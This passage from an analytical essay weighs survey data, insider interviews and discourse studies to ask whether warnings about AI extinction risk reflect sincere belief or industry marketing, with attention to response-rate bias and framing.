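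The best-known question is about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this wording for the 2023 survey, and Portfolio describes the newer question in nearly the same terms. In the newer survey, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, compared with 5% and 16.2% in 2023. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

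These estimates cover more than extinction. A respondent who expects people to survive but lose all control over their future could answer 50% without expecting anyone to die. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the 2023 survey. AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* that it randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the question, including one limited to the next hundred years, and that each version produced a median of 5% or 10% in 2023. This shows that small changes in wording matter little, but not that researchers can accurately estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

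The low response rate is a more serious problem, because people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about its dangers. A survey at Harvard shows how much this self-selection might distort results. People who had chosen to attend a public event on AI's existential risk were asked a question adapted from the 2023 survey before the event started, and their mean answer was 50.5%. Part of the gap between the two surveys' results may come from changes to the wording and the two years between them. Low response rates are common in this field. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts, but only 20% of those invited through channels the researchers could track completed the survey.

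If none of the people who ignored AI Impacts' invitation would have put the probability at 10% or more, the roughly 760 respondents who did would make up just under 4% of everyone invited. If the people who did not answer were half as likely as respondents to give such a figure, the share would be about 28%. Both shares are well below the 51% in the headlines.

But even by the lowest number, hundreds of published researchers take the danger seriously, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few executives invented it. According to the survey paper, the sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. The belief is also older than the companies' campaign. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey published in 2018 in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance of outcomes such as extinction if AI reached human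 level. Executives could still have made researchers more worried since then.

Statements from company insiders need more caution. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, released with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. When the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

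In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported another survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. People can hold this policy view for reasons other than the risk of extinction, but someone trying to advertise AI is unlikely to hold it.

### What the wording of a text can show

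In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 American texts. These were articles from CNN and the New York Times, statements by scientific organisations and influential experts, and documents from government departments' websites that connected AI with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. The researchers labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" and "adversary", and counted how often each appeared.

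They found two main kinds of language. Threat-based language names an opponent, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures. Risk-based language describes more diffuse future harms and proposes regulation and monitoring to prevent them. Biden's 2023 order was mostly risk-based, with "regulation" accounting for 20.3% of its coded passages and "militarization" for 1.6%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the shares were 3.3% and 10.7%. That report also mentioned China 696 times.

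The finding supports what the American cases suggested, which is that officials who used the language of emergency were usually talking about a foreign rival, while Biden's officials asked for safety reports in the language of ordinary regulation. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells selected government documents for discussing AI as a danger, so their sample cannot show how often the government talks about AI that way. Some of their labels are also debatable. They class the extinction statement of May 2023 as threat-based, although its 22 words name no opponent and include "risk" or "risks" twice.

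*The Stories We Govern By* uses a much smaller sample. Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev chose three manifesto-like texts, each by a prominent voice in a different camp. In its problem statement, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for international controls and an "off switch". Marc Andreessen presents technology as the answer to every material problem in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. In its research philosophy, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded, says it wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems.

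Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such stories can narrow the policies a government considers. They describe their work as a snapshot, and three texts can illustrate that argument but not prove it. None of the three comes from a government or a frontier developer, so we can learn little from the comparison about the people most often accused. It does show that a story about the future can suit its author's interests without mentioning extinction. Andreessen, for example, invests in AI companies, and his manifesto treats regulation as an obstacle to progress.

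In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Sasha Luccioni and Travis LaCroix argue that industry leaders actively cultivate alarm about AI, which makes their products look powerful and valuable. They compare the alarm to a moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for an outcry in which newspapers and politicians inflate a minor incident into a threat to society. Cohen's panics usually targeted a marginal group, but here, they argue, the chief executives, scientists and investors who sell the technology are raising the alarm about an imaginary, superhuman version of their own products.

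Luccioni and LaCroix argue from cited examples and social theory, not from a systematic sample of company statements. They say that well-meaning protesters strengthen the same story by treating AI as a single powerful agent. This complicates the charge that the warnings are a deliberate tactic, because a frightened executive could also help the companies' marketing without meaning to.

People also choose how to talk about AI for reasons other than persuasion. For *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and analysed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts. They identified three main debates, one of which was whether to slow AI down or speed it up. They found that professionals used familiar ways of framing AI to keep up with the news, talk to people outside their field, decide who was responsible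 for its effects and weigh competing goals. A researcher who talks about extinction may simply have picked up that way of talking from her colleagues.

None of these methods can reveal intent, because a believer and a cynic could publish the same sentence and a coder would give it the same label. Word counts show what a speaker emphasised, but detecting exaggeration requires comparing the speaker's public statements with private ones.
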